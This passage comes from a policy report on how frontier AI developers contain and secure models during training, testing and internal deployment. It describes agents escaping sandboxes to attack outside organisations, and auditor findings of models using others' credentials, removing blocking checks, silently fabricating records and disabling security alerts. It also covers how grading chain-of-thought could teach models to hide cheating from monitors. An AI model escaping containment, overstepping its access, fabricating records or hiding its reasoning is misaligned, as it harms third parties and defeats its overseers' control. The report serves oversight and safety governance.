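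There is a good case that OpenAI followed the rule. It acted 25 days before it had a Critical determination, earlier than the halt clause requires. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the slowdown as required by the framework. By 18 August the company had defined stronger requirements for isolating workloads and networks, and Astra work that didn't meet them had to wait. If those requirements count as a Critical standard, OpenAI had specified one before it designated any model as Critical, and the clause no longer required a halt. The framework also requires the advisory group to recommend measures that are as targeted and non-disruptive as possible, which favours a selective pause over a general one.

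Altman presented the slowdown as keeping a promise. ARY News' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026) quotes him as saying the company had always said it would act if capabilities were outpacing safety.

On the opposite reading, OpenAI had no security standard for Critical models in August. It had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but Astra reached that level before it had done so. The security list of 7 August described controls that OpenAI was still putting in place and set no standard for them. On this reading, the clause required OpenAI to halt all of Astra's development as soon as Critical capability became likely. Instead, some of Astra's training continued throughout the month, and OpenAI restarted the large run for its successors four days before the designation.

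OpenAI also had plenty of warning, since it wrote the Critical definition in 2025 and forecast High capability in December of that year. John Strand, who owns a security company, objects in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* that AI developers had been telling everyone else for more than a year that safeguards were necessary but had not put them in place themselves.

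OpenAI probably met the wording of the halt clause, but only if a set of requirements spread over several blog posts counts as a specified standard. It had said it expected to settle the standard before needing it, and it did not. This isn't a clear breach, because OpenAI had stated an expectation, which is weaker than a promise. But settling the rules early was meant to avoid writing them while a possibly Critical model was already in training, which is what OpenAI ended up doing.

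The September failure shows that the clause requires too little. It doesn't show whether OpenAI complied, because a company can follow a rule and still build a weak environment. A better clause would end the halt only when the developer had built the protections and had failed to break them in a serious test. OpenAI came closer to this in September than in August, since it attacked its own defences and repaired them before restarting.

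### Anthropic's pauses and its changed commitment

Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Like most of OpenAI's pauses, this one came after an incident, because Anthropic's models had already broken into three organisations' systems during tests.

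Infocom reports that Anthropic later delayed pretraining new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was independent of any security incident. A delay before pretraining gives a developer time to strengthen security before the new model exists, when there are no weights to steal and no agents to contain. Six weeks would cover about two-thirds of a two-month upgrade.

Anthropic made these decisions after weakening its written commitment to pause development. Its earlier policy pledged to do so if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that, under the February 2026 version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

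The argument for the change is that if a careful company stops alone, a less careful one may overtake it. But as with cutting off internet access, a rival's lead doesn't affect whether a given sandbox can contain a given model.

OpenAI, too, may lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions make the exception narrower than a general exemption for companies without a lead.

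Still, Anthropic paused in August under the weaker commitment, and OpenAI continued some of Astra's training under the stricter one, so written commitments evidently explain only part of what the companies did. A clear commitment is useful nonetheless, because it lets staff and outsiders say in advance what should happen and then check whether it did.

### False alarms

Early triggers will sometimes be wrong, and stopping a training run delays research. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Amelia Glaese, an OpenAI vice president, said in August that people couldn't proceed with their work until training runs met the new requirements. A developer that stopped its runs after every worrying forecast would get little research done.

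But researchers faced long waits in August because OpenAI was still building the secure environments when Astra needed them. If it had started two months earlier, it could have moved much of the work across with a short interruption. Stronger sandboxes, fewer shared services and wider monitoring would have been sensible even before OpenAI knew which flaws the agents would use. OpenAI could fairly reply that it would still have built some of the wrong things before July, because it learned from the Hugging Face attack which specific weaknesses to fix.

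An early trigger also doesn't have to stop research. When a forecast or test result reaches the starting point set by the margin, the developer can begin building the new environment while work continues in the existing one. It needs to pause work only if a model may have reached the threshold before the new environment is ready. After a false alarm, the developer will have built the environment earlier than necessary and paid to run stricter controls for a while.

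That cost has a rough upper limit as long as capability keeps growing. Suppose the developer assumes a doubling time of 4.7 months and starts the upgrade at 64% of the threshold, but the true doubling time is 8 months. Its models will reach the threshold about five months after they pass 64%. With monthly tests and a two-month upgrade, the new environment will be ready two to three months before the developer needs it. If progress stopped, the developer would have paid for containment it never needed, although the better protection for the weights would still help prevent theft.

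Developers should also repeat a test before making an expensive change, because this can avoid some false alarms and costs far less than moving a training run. They should restrict the model's access while they wait for the result.

A forecast alone will rarely justify pausing research, because the developer can still prevent the harm by building the secure environment in time. The case for a pause becomes much stronger once the model exists, testing can't rule out the dangerous capability, and the secure environment isn't ready.

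## What each stage of development should require

Before resuming work after a pause or an upgrade, a developer has to decide which activities to allow and what evidence each one needs. These decisions depend on the stage of development, because an agent that can read staff messages and change company code can do harm that a stored checkpoint can't.

### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI's requirements, published on 18 November 2026, include a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before the model moves from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), lists four layers of protection: alignment, isolation, classifiers that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring and response. OpenAI relies on different layers at different stages.

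| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training, testing and research use in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Practical work by staff, outside the isolated environments | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | Wide use by individuals and organisations | Alignment, classifiers and investigation after the event |

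The order makes sense because the developer has to relax the isolation before a model can reach staff's files and tools and help with their work, and by then the developer needs good evidence that the model behaves well. But the review before internal deployment replaces a protection that staff can check fairly directly, by inspecting and attacking the closed network, with reliance on the model's tendencies, which they can only estimate from samples of its behaviour.

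OpenAI gives three reasons for controlling models more tightly during research than in later use. Models in research haven't finished their safety training and reviews. Researchers sometimes use much larger setups than the public gets, such as the 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem. Training involves a huge number of actions that no person checks individually.

The scheme is an incomplete guide to security. All four layers limit what the model does or what its users can do with it, and a thief who copies a checkpoint avoids most of them. Giving the model its first tools in reinforcement learning and reducing its refusals for capability testing also deserve separate reviews, but the scheme includes both in its broad research stage.

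### Pretraining

The main threat during pretraining is theft of the weights, so securing them matters most. Isolation and monitoring do little, because the model takes no actions. Cyber tests are still unreliable at this stage, so the developer should base weight security on the cyber capability it expects the model to have by the end of reinforcement learning.

Before reinforcement learning starts, the developer has little model behaviour to judge, so the decision to start should depend on the security of the training environment. Reviewers should estimate how capable the model might become by the end of the run, including on a pessimistic forecast, and check whether the environment has withstood attacks at that level. If it hasn't, the developer can delay the run at fairly low risk, as long as the weights are strongly protected.

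### Reinforcement learning

Once the model has tools, isolation becomes the main protection and monitoring becomes the second. Evidence of alignment is useful but goes out of date quickly. In December 2026, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explained that the company counts the misalignment flags its monitors raise during training and uses the counts to help decide whether to continue, change or pause a run.

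A rise in the amount of misbehaviour the monitors detect is a good reason to pause, because training may be rewarding it. A fall is harder to interpret, because the model may be behaving better or may be misbehaving in ways the monitors don't detect. OpenAI acknowledges that its monitors can miss misbehaviour and that rare failures may take a long time to appear.

The escape of 20 September shows why developers can't rely much on monitoring unless it leads to a quick stop. Staff began reviewing the alert quickly, but 日本時事新聞 reports that they stopped the job only after two and a half hours. OpenAI's rule gives them 30 minutes to establish that an alert is a false alarm. OpenAI now stops a job automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. That is the right fix, because deciding to stop took far longer than noticing the problem.

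While its largest run was on hold in August, OpenAI did smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and check the safeguards. Smaller runs like these are a sensible condition for a large run, but new skills may appear only at the larger scale, so the developer also needs to test checkpoints during the large run. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists training as one of the times when developers' policies call for evaluations.

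### A safety case for a training run

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to proceed. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to safety-critical industries and defines a safety case as an argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already argued that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to train as well as to release.

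On 29 September 2026, nine days after the escape, OpenAI proposed guidelines for building such a case for reinforcement learning. The Indian Express describes three parts: alignment training, containment and monitoring. Each part can be written as a claim that the developer has to support. The measures below are OpenAI's, but the wording of the claims and the final column are this report's interpretation.

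| Claim | Measures OpenAI recommends | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Training won't teach the model to break rules. | Clean the training tasks, penalise attempts to exploit the test environment, and track whether the model recognises tests | Reviews of the tasks and of earlier runs, and alignment tests on successive checkpoints |
| A model that breaks rules can't reach anything important. | Strengthen the sandboxes and the systems around them, and have checkpoints attack them | Failed escape attempts by agents as skilled as the model in training |
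| If it does get out, the developer will stop it in time. | Monitor live, alert someone on call, pause runs automatically, and keep records that agents can't alter | The share of planted or past incidents that the monitors catch, and the time each stop takes |

OpenAI says automated graders shouldn't see a model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before acting. If a grader penalizes a model for writing that it plans to cheat, training may teach the model to cheat without writing about it. The monitors would then lose some of their best evidence, so training that seems to improve alignment could weaken the monitoring claim.

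The case needs evidence for all three claims because the expected number of harmful escapes depends on each of them. Suppose, using invented figures, that a run involves 10 million attempts at tasks and the agent tries to get out in one attempt in 10,000. That makes 1,000 tries. If containment fails to stop one in 1,000 of them, the developer should expect one escape. If monitoring stops nine escapes in ten before they do harm, the expected number of harmful escapes is 0.1.

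Multiplying the three rates assumes they are independent, but a model that has learned to hide its intentions may be both more likely to try to escape and harder to monitor. The true risk would then be higher than the product of the rates, and the developer might not know by how much.

OpenAI admits that its safety cases fall short of those in other industries. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says that the "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability" makes it difficult to match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power. This is a fair admission, because engineers can measure how often a valve fails and expect next month's valves to behave much the same, whereas a model changes during the run that the case covers and can look for ways around the protections.

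In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI followed them fully, but doubts that they would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. He also worries about what he calls the "enumeration pattern", presumably because a developer can address every risk on its list and still fail to anticipate one that isn't on it. The containment tests described earlier help, because an attacking agent can try attacks the developer didn't list.

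A written safety case also depends on people acting on it. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he resigned, argues that the company's problem is its culture rather than a missing rule. He wants AI companies to have the kind of redundancy that lets nuclear plants and airports survive human error, according to The News' *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. How OpenAI's staff handled the June alert partly supports his view. A good safety case would therefore account for the chance that staff make the wrong decision, and include an automatic pause.

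Even a modest safety case is useful because it shows the developer which result would invalidate it. For example, the claim that containment will hold may rest on tests in which last month's checkpoint tried to break it. If the new checkpoint is much better at cyberattacks, those tests no longer support the claim, and the developer should stop the run until it has tested containment again.

### Why testing may need the strictest containment

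For capability testing, the developer reduces the model's refusals and switches off the classifiers that would block cyber attacks. Of OpenAI's four layers, that leaves isolation, monitoring and whatever alignment the model has apart from its refusals. According to the Spanish-language site Diario TI, OpenAI didn't have monitoring for misaligned behaviour in place in July either. The Hugging Face attack began in a test whose safety depended almost entirely on isolation.

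In most settings, a monitor can treat an attempt to exploit a server as a warning sign, but in a cyber test the model is told to attack. The monitor therefore has to determine whether the server is a permitted target, and agents may reach a forbidden target through a permitted one.

Tests for Critical capability measure whether a model can defeat hardened systems, and the test environment is itself a hardened system. A model that passes may also be able to defeat the software barriers around the test, so the developer has to build the environment on the assumption that the model will pass. For the most dangerous tests, it is better to use barriers that no software exploit can cross, such as having no network cable, and to keep valuable passwords, code and checkpoints out of the environment.

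Reinforcement learning arguably needs stricter containment than testing. Suppose a test involves 2,000 attempts and the agent attacks its environment in one out of 100, while a training run involves 10 million attempts with an attack in one out of 10,000. Containment would have to withstand 20 attacks during the test and 1,000 during training. A training run may also include cyber tasks, which would make it resemble a very long test.

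But each attack during a test is likely to be stronger than one during training, because the agents don't refuse and have the best tools and generous budgets. Strict containment is also cheaper for tests, which need fewer machines and staff for less time. The most convincing rule is to apply the strictest containment to any work that asks a model to attack things, whether in testing or training. OpenAI came close to this in August when it extended the security it required for Astra to all other cyber-related work.

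The version with reduced refusals could accept every hacking task and still stay within its permitted scope, but the training that removes refusals might also weaken that restraint. Alignment tests of the ordinary version wouldn't show this, so the developer should test the altered version separately before giving it difficult targets. Because few files would be more useful to a thief, the developer should also create this version inside the test environment and delete it afterwards.

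Before the model moves to the next stage, the developer needs a capability level it can justify. It should also count every attempt to leave the test environment, including failed ones. Mowshowitz argues, in discussing OpenAI's guidelines, that an attempt should count as a misalignment incident even if a safeguard prevents it. This matters most just before internal deployment, which relies much more on alignment than testing does. A blocked escape shows that isolation worked, but it also suggests that the model is misaligned.

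### Internal deployment

Before OpenAI lets a model out of isolation, it tests the model's alignment and its "monitorability", or how well monitors can detect its misbehaviour. Some tests look for particular failures, such as getting around security restrictions. Others replay records of staff using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to see how the new model would have acted. OpenAI also installs the classifiers against cyber and biological misuse that it uses for the public, and generally requires staff who use Codex to turn on a feature that checks risky actions and refers them back to the user.

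These tests are better at comparing models than at predicting how often one will misbehave. OpenAI studied models that often reason about what a test is looking for and, surprisingly, found that they respected warnings more often in real use than in similar tests. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use. A low score is a good reason to hold a model back, but a developer can't assume the model will fail as often in real use as it did in the test.

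OpenAI also uses auditor agents that change tasks and environments to try to provoke misbehaviour. They have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and trying to cross sandbox boundaries to recover lost data. In one case, a model made up replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI plans to make such audits a core source of evidence for its safety cases. The audits suit this stage because an agent with staff-level access could easily repeat these failures.

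Some failures involve no apparent intent to break rules. A user told one of OpenAI's agents not to send Slack messages, and the agent turned off security alerts because it interpreted the instruction as covering them. Better alignment training might prevent this mistake, but denying agents any permission to change security systems is a simpler protection. For a model with Critical cyber skill, developers should rely more on limits like this than on evidence of good intentions. Astra's conflicting results in OpenAI's honeypot and AISI's simulation show how much that evidence depends on the setting.

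OpenAI's framework requires High-standard protection against misalignment only for large-scale internal deployment. But deployment size is a poor measure of danger, since ten engineers whose agents can change the login system may create more risk than 1,000 staff who use a model to edit documents. The requirement should instead depend on what the model can reach. The developer should widen that reach in steps, as OpenAI did when it restored access to its long-running model in July.

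A model that fails the review doesn't have to be scrapped. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it was more deceptive than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI hopes to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning. Both faults would also be serious in a model with access to company code, so developers should be able to send a model back for more training for the same reasons when they review it before internal deployment.

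### Outside testing

Outside testers can test the model at any point from reinforcement learning onwards. The security of this testing depends mainly on where the agents run. If the agents' tools are on the testers' machines, the testers have to contain the agents, and their environment should withstand the same test attacks as the developer's own before they get a version of the model with reduced refusals. If the testers work inside the developer's environment, the developer's containment applies, but more people have access to sensitive material.

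OpenAI now uses the second arrangement as well, having signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November 2026. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, these organisations can get access to checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. Most of this work doesn't require downloading weights.

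Apollo will examine whether a model could secretly work against its developer. It has four claims to check:

- training didn't reward such behaviour;
- strong tests don't provoke it;
- no model has attempted it during internal use;
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The claims cover training, testing, internal use and monitoring, so an assessor could check each one before the developer relies on it. The first claim, for example, should be settled before internal deployment. An assessor who starts after staff begin using the model can still find a problem, but the model will already have had access to the company's systems.

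The developer should also revisit earlier decisions when outside test results call them into question. If an outside tester draws out more cyber capability than the developer did, the developer has been training and testing the model under a rating that was too low. It should raise the rating immediately and check what the model did while the lower rating was in place.

### A model that outgrows its rating

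Suppose a developer forecasts that its next model will have High cyber capability by the end of training. The developer protects the weights at the High standard from the first checkpoint. During pretraining, it builds a reinforcement learning environment and has its strongest existing model attack that environment. After the attacks fail, the developer completes its safety case and begins training the new model with tools.

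The developer tests the model's cyber skill after each tenth of the training run. At 40%, the model makes no progress against hardened targets, but at 50% it finds a zero-day in a fully updated browser and builds a working exploit without help. The Critical level requires exploits in "many" systems, so the developer can't yet call the model Critical based on one browser, but it can't rule that level out either.

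It should respond in this order:

1. Stop the run and block the model's access to tools.
2. Move every checkpoint made since the 40% test to stronger storage, because the test doesn't show when the skill appeared.
3. Search the records of that tenth of the run for attempts to leave the environment, and replace any passwords or keys that the agents could have reached.
4. Test the 50% checkpoint in the strictest environment available.
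5. Rewrite the safety case, since the agents that attacked the training environment were weaker than the model it now has to contain.

OpenAI's framework would require some of this, through its halt clause and its extra safeguards for models forecast to reach Critical. It doesn't mention searching earlier records, which may be the most urgent step because a model this skilled could have escaped before the test revealed its ability.

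If the deeper tests show that the model is Critical, the developer can resume with small runs in the stronger environment and expand them as the safeguards hold up. If they show that it is only High, the developer should still not return to the old environment, because half of the training remains. The developer may also go back to the 40% checkpoint, for example if misbehaviour increased after that point, but it would then have to delete the later checkpoints or keep protecting them.

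The table lists the requirements for both levels. Entries marked "published" are rules or practices that OpenAI has announced, and those marked "proposed" are based on the arguments in this report.

| Stage | High | Critical, or Critical not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Published: High-standard security controls. Proposed: apply them from the first checkpoint, based on a forecast. | Published: extra safeguards during development, and a halt at Critical until a standard exists. Proposed: finish and attack the training environment before the model gets tools. |
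| Reinforcement learning | Published: no live internet, and monitoring of all runs with tools. Proposed: cyber tests after set amounts of training. | Published: the strictest isolation. Proposed: a new safety case when a checkpoint outgrows the agents that tested its containment. |
| Capability testing | Published: the strictest isolation for cyber work, and monitoring of tests with tools. Proposed: separate alignment tests for the version with reduced refusals. | Published: the same as for High. Proposed: physical disconnection where possible, and deletion of the altered version afterwards. |
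| Internal deployment | Published: alignment and monitorability tests, and protection against misalignment before large-scale use. Proposed: the same protection before any use that reaches code or infrastructure. | Published: monitoring of all use with tools. Proposed: no right to change security systems or read checkpoints, and wider access only in steps. |
| Outside testing | Published: tests by third parties where OpenAI considers them warranted and they are available. Proposed: a security review of the testers' environment. | Published: recommended security controls for riskier work. Proposed: the testers' environment must withstand the same attacks as the developer's. |

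The published safeguards are weakest for outside testing of a Critical model. OpenAI has publicly committed only to recommending security controls to its testing partners, although they may run the model's most dangerous version on machines that OpenAI doesn't manage. Until a partner's environment has passed a serious containment test, it is safer for the partner to run its riskiest tests in the developer's environment.

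## Who sets the requirements and who checks them

When OpenAI assessed Astra in the summer of 2026, it ran most of the tests, decided the capability level, wrote the security rules and bore the cost of the delay. That is a conflict of interest even if everyone at the company is honest, because every cautious decision in a close case delays its work and costs it money. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, describes the same problem across the industry, where companies decide for themselves which of their models are dangerous and how much protection is enough.

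A developer also bears only part of the harm it risks. In July, for example, Hugging Face had to deal with agents that OpenAI had failed to contain. By the rule given earlier, the public gains from stronger security when the probability of a dangerous capability exceeds *C*/*L*, the cost divided by the avoidable loss. A developer that bears only a fraction *f* of the loss gains only when the probability exceeds *C*/(*fL*). If the cost is 5% of the loss, the public gains when the probability is above 5%, but a developer that bears a quarter of the loss gains only when it is above 20%.

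These figures are invented, but they show that legal liability matters because it raises *f*. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants companies to remain liable for damage even when they comply with new safety rules.

OpenAI behaved better over Astra than this simple theory predicts. It announced its suspicion early and then gave Astra its highest rating, at some disadvantage to itself. Companies also worry about their reputation and their staff, and a Critical rating may even help sell a model to security firms. The conflict of interest could therefore bias a rating upward or downward, and outsiders can't tell which from the rating alone.

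### What the law requires before release

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for those models and the buildings and hardware that hold them. Companies can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta declined.

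The Code requires a company to set a security goal that specifies which attackers its protections should stop. The goal must cover insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state, and must take account of the current and expected capabilities of the company's models. A strong result on a cyber test should therefore lead to a more demanding goal, although the company decides by how much. The security duties apply throughout a model's life, including training, and extend to models that might copy out their own weights. The Code also calls for lighter evaluations at set points during development.

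A model is exempt from the Code's security commitment if it is less capable than some model whose weights anyone can download. The exemption makes sense as a rule about theft, for the reasons given earlier about old checkpoints, but an exempt model could still attack the systems around it. The Act may also not cover models that a company never intends to sell, because its duties apply to models on the European market. For example, OpenAI never meant to release the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

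California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company protects unreleased weights and how it manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The company must also send the state regular summaries of its assessments of internal use.

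Under SB 53, each developer defines its own thresholds and explains what it will do when a model reaches them. The law doesn't prescribe a level of security for a given cyber capability. But the state can penalise a developer for breaking its published framework. Including a voluntary promise in the framework therefore makes it enforceable, which gives developers a reason to keep the wording vague.

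The law is weak on theft because a developer must report stolen weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or injury, and a thief might hold the weights for months before using them. The European Code is stronger here because it requires a first report within five days of discovering a serious breach, including one in which weights leave the company.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended, follows the Californian approach but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the Act's starting date as 1 January 2027, so its main duties don't yet apply in December 2026. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* groups Illinois' SB 315 with the Californian and New York laws as a transparency bill. That suggests SB 315 requires disclosure but lets developers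 choose their own level of security, though a developer would have to check the bill's final terms and starting date before relying on this.

| Rule | Duty before release | Does measured cyber capability change it? | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Adequate security throughout the model's life, with a stated goal | Yes, but the company sets the goal | In force, and the Commission has had enforcement powers since August |
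| California's SB 53 | A published framework covering unreleased weights and internal use | Only through the company's own thresholds | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | A similar published framework | Only through the company's own thresholds | Main duties start in January 2027 |

The federal government uses cyber capability to decide which models it wants to examine. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs two security agencies to develop a classified benchmark for this purpose. The Cipher Brief's *When Hackers Get AI Co-Pilots* reports that the order asks developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to such models before release. The arrangement is voluntary, and The National Law Review's *Technological Shifts Compel New Executive Orders for AI and Quantum Computing* notes that the order expressly rules out treating it as a permit. The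 access also comes too late to protect a training cluster, because the developer has already finished training the model.

Ten days after the order, the government forced Anthropic to take its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) describes a "pickup game" in which officials and the company made up the rules as they went. Anthropic disputed the decision and restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement with the government. The episode shows that the government can act against a dangerous model without a capability-based law. But a developer can't build the right environment months ahead if it doesn't know what the government will require.

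### Outside checks

Governments have tested OpenAI's models and products under voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes how the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer. CAISI found two previously unknown flaws and combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent. The resulting attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. Britain's AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse.

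Both bodies found problems that OpenAI had missed, which is the best argument for outside testing. But they examined products and their safeguards, so a good result would have revealed little about the security of OpenAI's training clusters. Governments may also struggle to do more. According to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), people in the industry doubt CAISI has the expertise and funding to examine increasingly complex models properly.

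METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review between 21 July and 11 August 2026. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes. A full check would have included a second visit, because OpenAI's experience in September showed that a repaired environment can soon fail again.

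In September, Anthropic pledged to give outside evaluators permanent access like that of its employees, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI's November agreements with four organisations are more limited, since access depends on what each assessment needs. Apollo Research, for example, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but says they don't fulfil Altman's pledge.

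He seems right about that. An employee who notices something odd in a log can look at the next log, but an assessor given selected material may have to ask for it. The company's caution is reasonable, because evaluators could take its secrets to a rival. METR and Redwood's researchers worked under escort, on OpenAI devices that never left the building. Such precautions reduce the risk without limiting which questions an evaluator can pursue.

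OpenAI says the first assessments will focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. These cover part of containment, but an assessor could complete them without finding out whether a spy could copy the checkpoints. In November, OpenAI also announced that researchers from Cathedral, a security firm, would use its models to attack its defences. OpenAI presents this as a way to find and fix weaknesses, and it may well be a good one. It is weaker as a check on OpenAI, because the company chose the firm and can decide what to publish.

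None of these arrangements, as the companies have described them, lets an outsider stop a training run. On 30 November, Amodei proposed giving governments that power. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes his plan, under which developers would assess risks before training a frontier model or using it internally, and government bodies or licensed third parties would test the model. The authorities could block the training or deployment of a model that didn't meet the security standard for its capability level.

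Amodei's proposal goes further than the framework Anthropic published in June, which covered developers according to their computing power and their revenue or research spending. Those criteria are easy to check, but they don't distinguish a model that can break out of a sandbox from one that can't. The unsigned hazard-scale proposal has a similar aim. Under it, American agencies would publish hazard levels and the safeguards each level needs within six months, as they already do for nuclear sites and for laboratories that handle pathogens. The levels would cover cyberattacks and loss of control, and independent examiners would work inside the companies.

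Either plan would take the choice of standard away from the company that has to pay to meet it. The authorities would still need to use judgement, because they would face the same problems as OpenAI with saturated tests and undefined words such as "hardened". They would also depend on the developer for access to the model. But unlike the developer, they would not lose sales by asking for another month of testing.

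### The accord and the planned standards body

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). These are sensible ways to supervise a company, but the accord has no legal force. An auditor also needs a standard to audit against, and if the company sets that standard, the auditor can find that the company kept its promises without checking whether they were strong enough.

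OpenAI says its agreements with the four evaluators fulfil commitments it made under the accord, so the accord may already have had some effect. Amodei welcomed the accord but pointed out that a single company could endanger the public by withdrawing from its voluntary commitments.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a standards body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on such a body. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* says the companies hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight.

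The standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would turn their public promises into practical benchmarks and help developers test models before release. The companies are still considering whether it should assess models itself. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that they first wanted federal oversight and are modelling the authority on FINRA, which regulates American brokers. But FINRA works under a government regulator, and a broker can't leave it and keep trading with the public. An AI developer could ignore the new authority, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has already rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards.

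A body of this kind could still help with security, because the companies' engineers know which controls are practical. For example, it could define what counts as a hardened target or run the same containment test at every member company. But it would be a poor final judge of whether its founders had passed that test.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published on 21 October, also asks governments to require frontier developers, companies that host or deploy models, and users to secure the systems they control. It cites the Hugging Face incident as a reason for stronger standards across the industry. The request is welcome, but "secure" needs a definition before a regulator can enforce the requirement, preferably one that becomes stricter as models get better at hacking.

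### The competition objection

If one developer delays a model for two months to build a safer environment and its rivals don't, the rivals may still reach the same capability, and the careful developer will have less money and influence when they do. OpenAI makes a version of this argument in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November. The company says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that it often makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

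A developer whose rivals are close behind risks losing ground if it delays. According to thezvi, Anthropic was in a strong position after OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September. But how much a developer loses depends on how long the delay lasts. OpenAI's September pause lasted only 11 days, while AISI thought leading open-weight models trailed the frontier on cyber tasks by four to seven months.

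The objection is also much weaker against rules that prevent theft than against rules that delay development. A company that spends heavily on research and then has its weights stolen loses its lead. Amodei treats protecting weights and research secrets, along with tighter controls on chip exports, as part of keeping America ahead of China. He argues that a larger lead would let American companies develop their models more carefully. Trump has used the same competition to argue for lighter rules. But if China would benefit from stolen American weights, lighter security rules could cause the United States to lose the lead he wants to protect.

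Some companies argue that they have to stay at the frontier to influence the others. Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, rival companies often become interested in that practice. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company can also set an example from second place. He suggested in September that Anthropic respond to OpenAI's cancelled release by holding back its own most capable models for a few months, without any formal agreement. That would have made OpenAI's caution less of a competitive disadvantage, but it depends on each company trusting the other to reciprocate.

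Competitors who formally agree to slow down may break antitrust law. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) treats this as a risk that companies can limit. Mowshowitz thinks the risk disappears if companies are following a law or settling a lawsuit. An agreement on how to test sandboxes is probably easier to defend than one on when to release products, since customers lose less from it.

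Some people think slowing AI development isn't enough. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control, Common Dreams reports (*As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's*, 2026). Amodei thinks a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

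### OpenAI's marginal-risk clause

The 2025 Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI lower its safeguards when another developer's High or Critical system lacks comparable protection. The reasoning is that the world is then already more dangerous, and OpenAI's caution can do less to reduce the danger. To use this exception, OpenAI must confirm that the other system lacks such protection, announce the change, and judge that it won't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also stay more protective than the other developer and share information that supports this claim.

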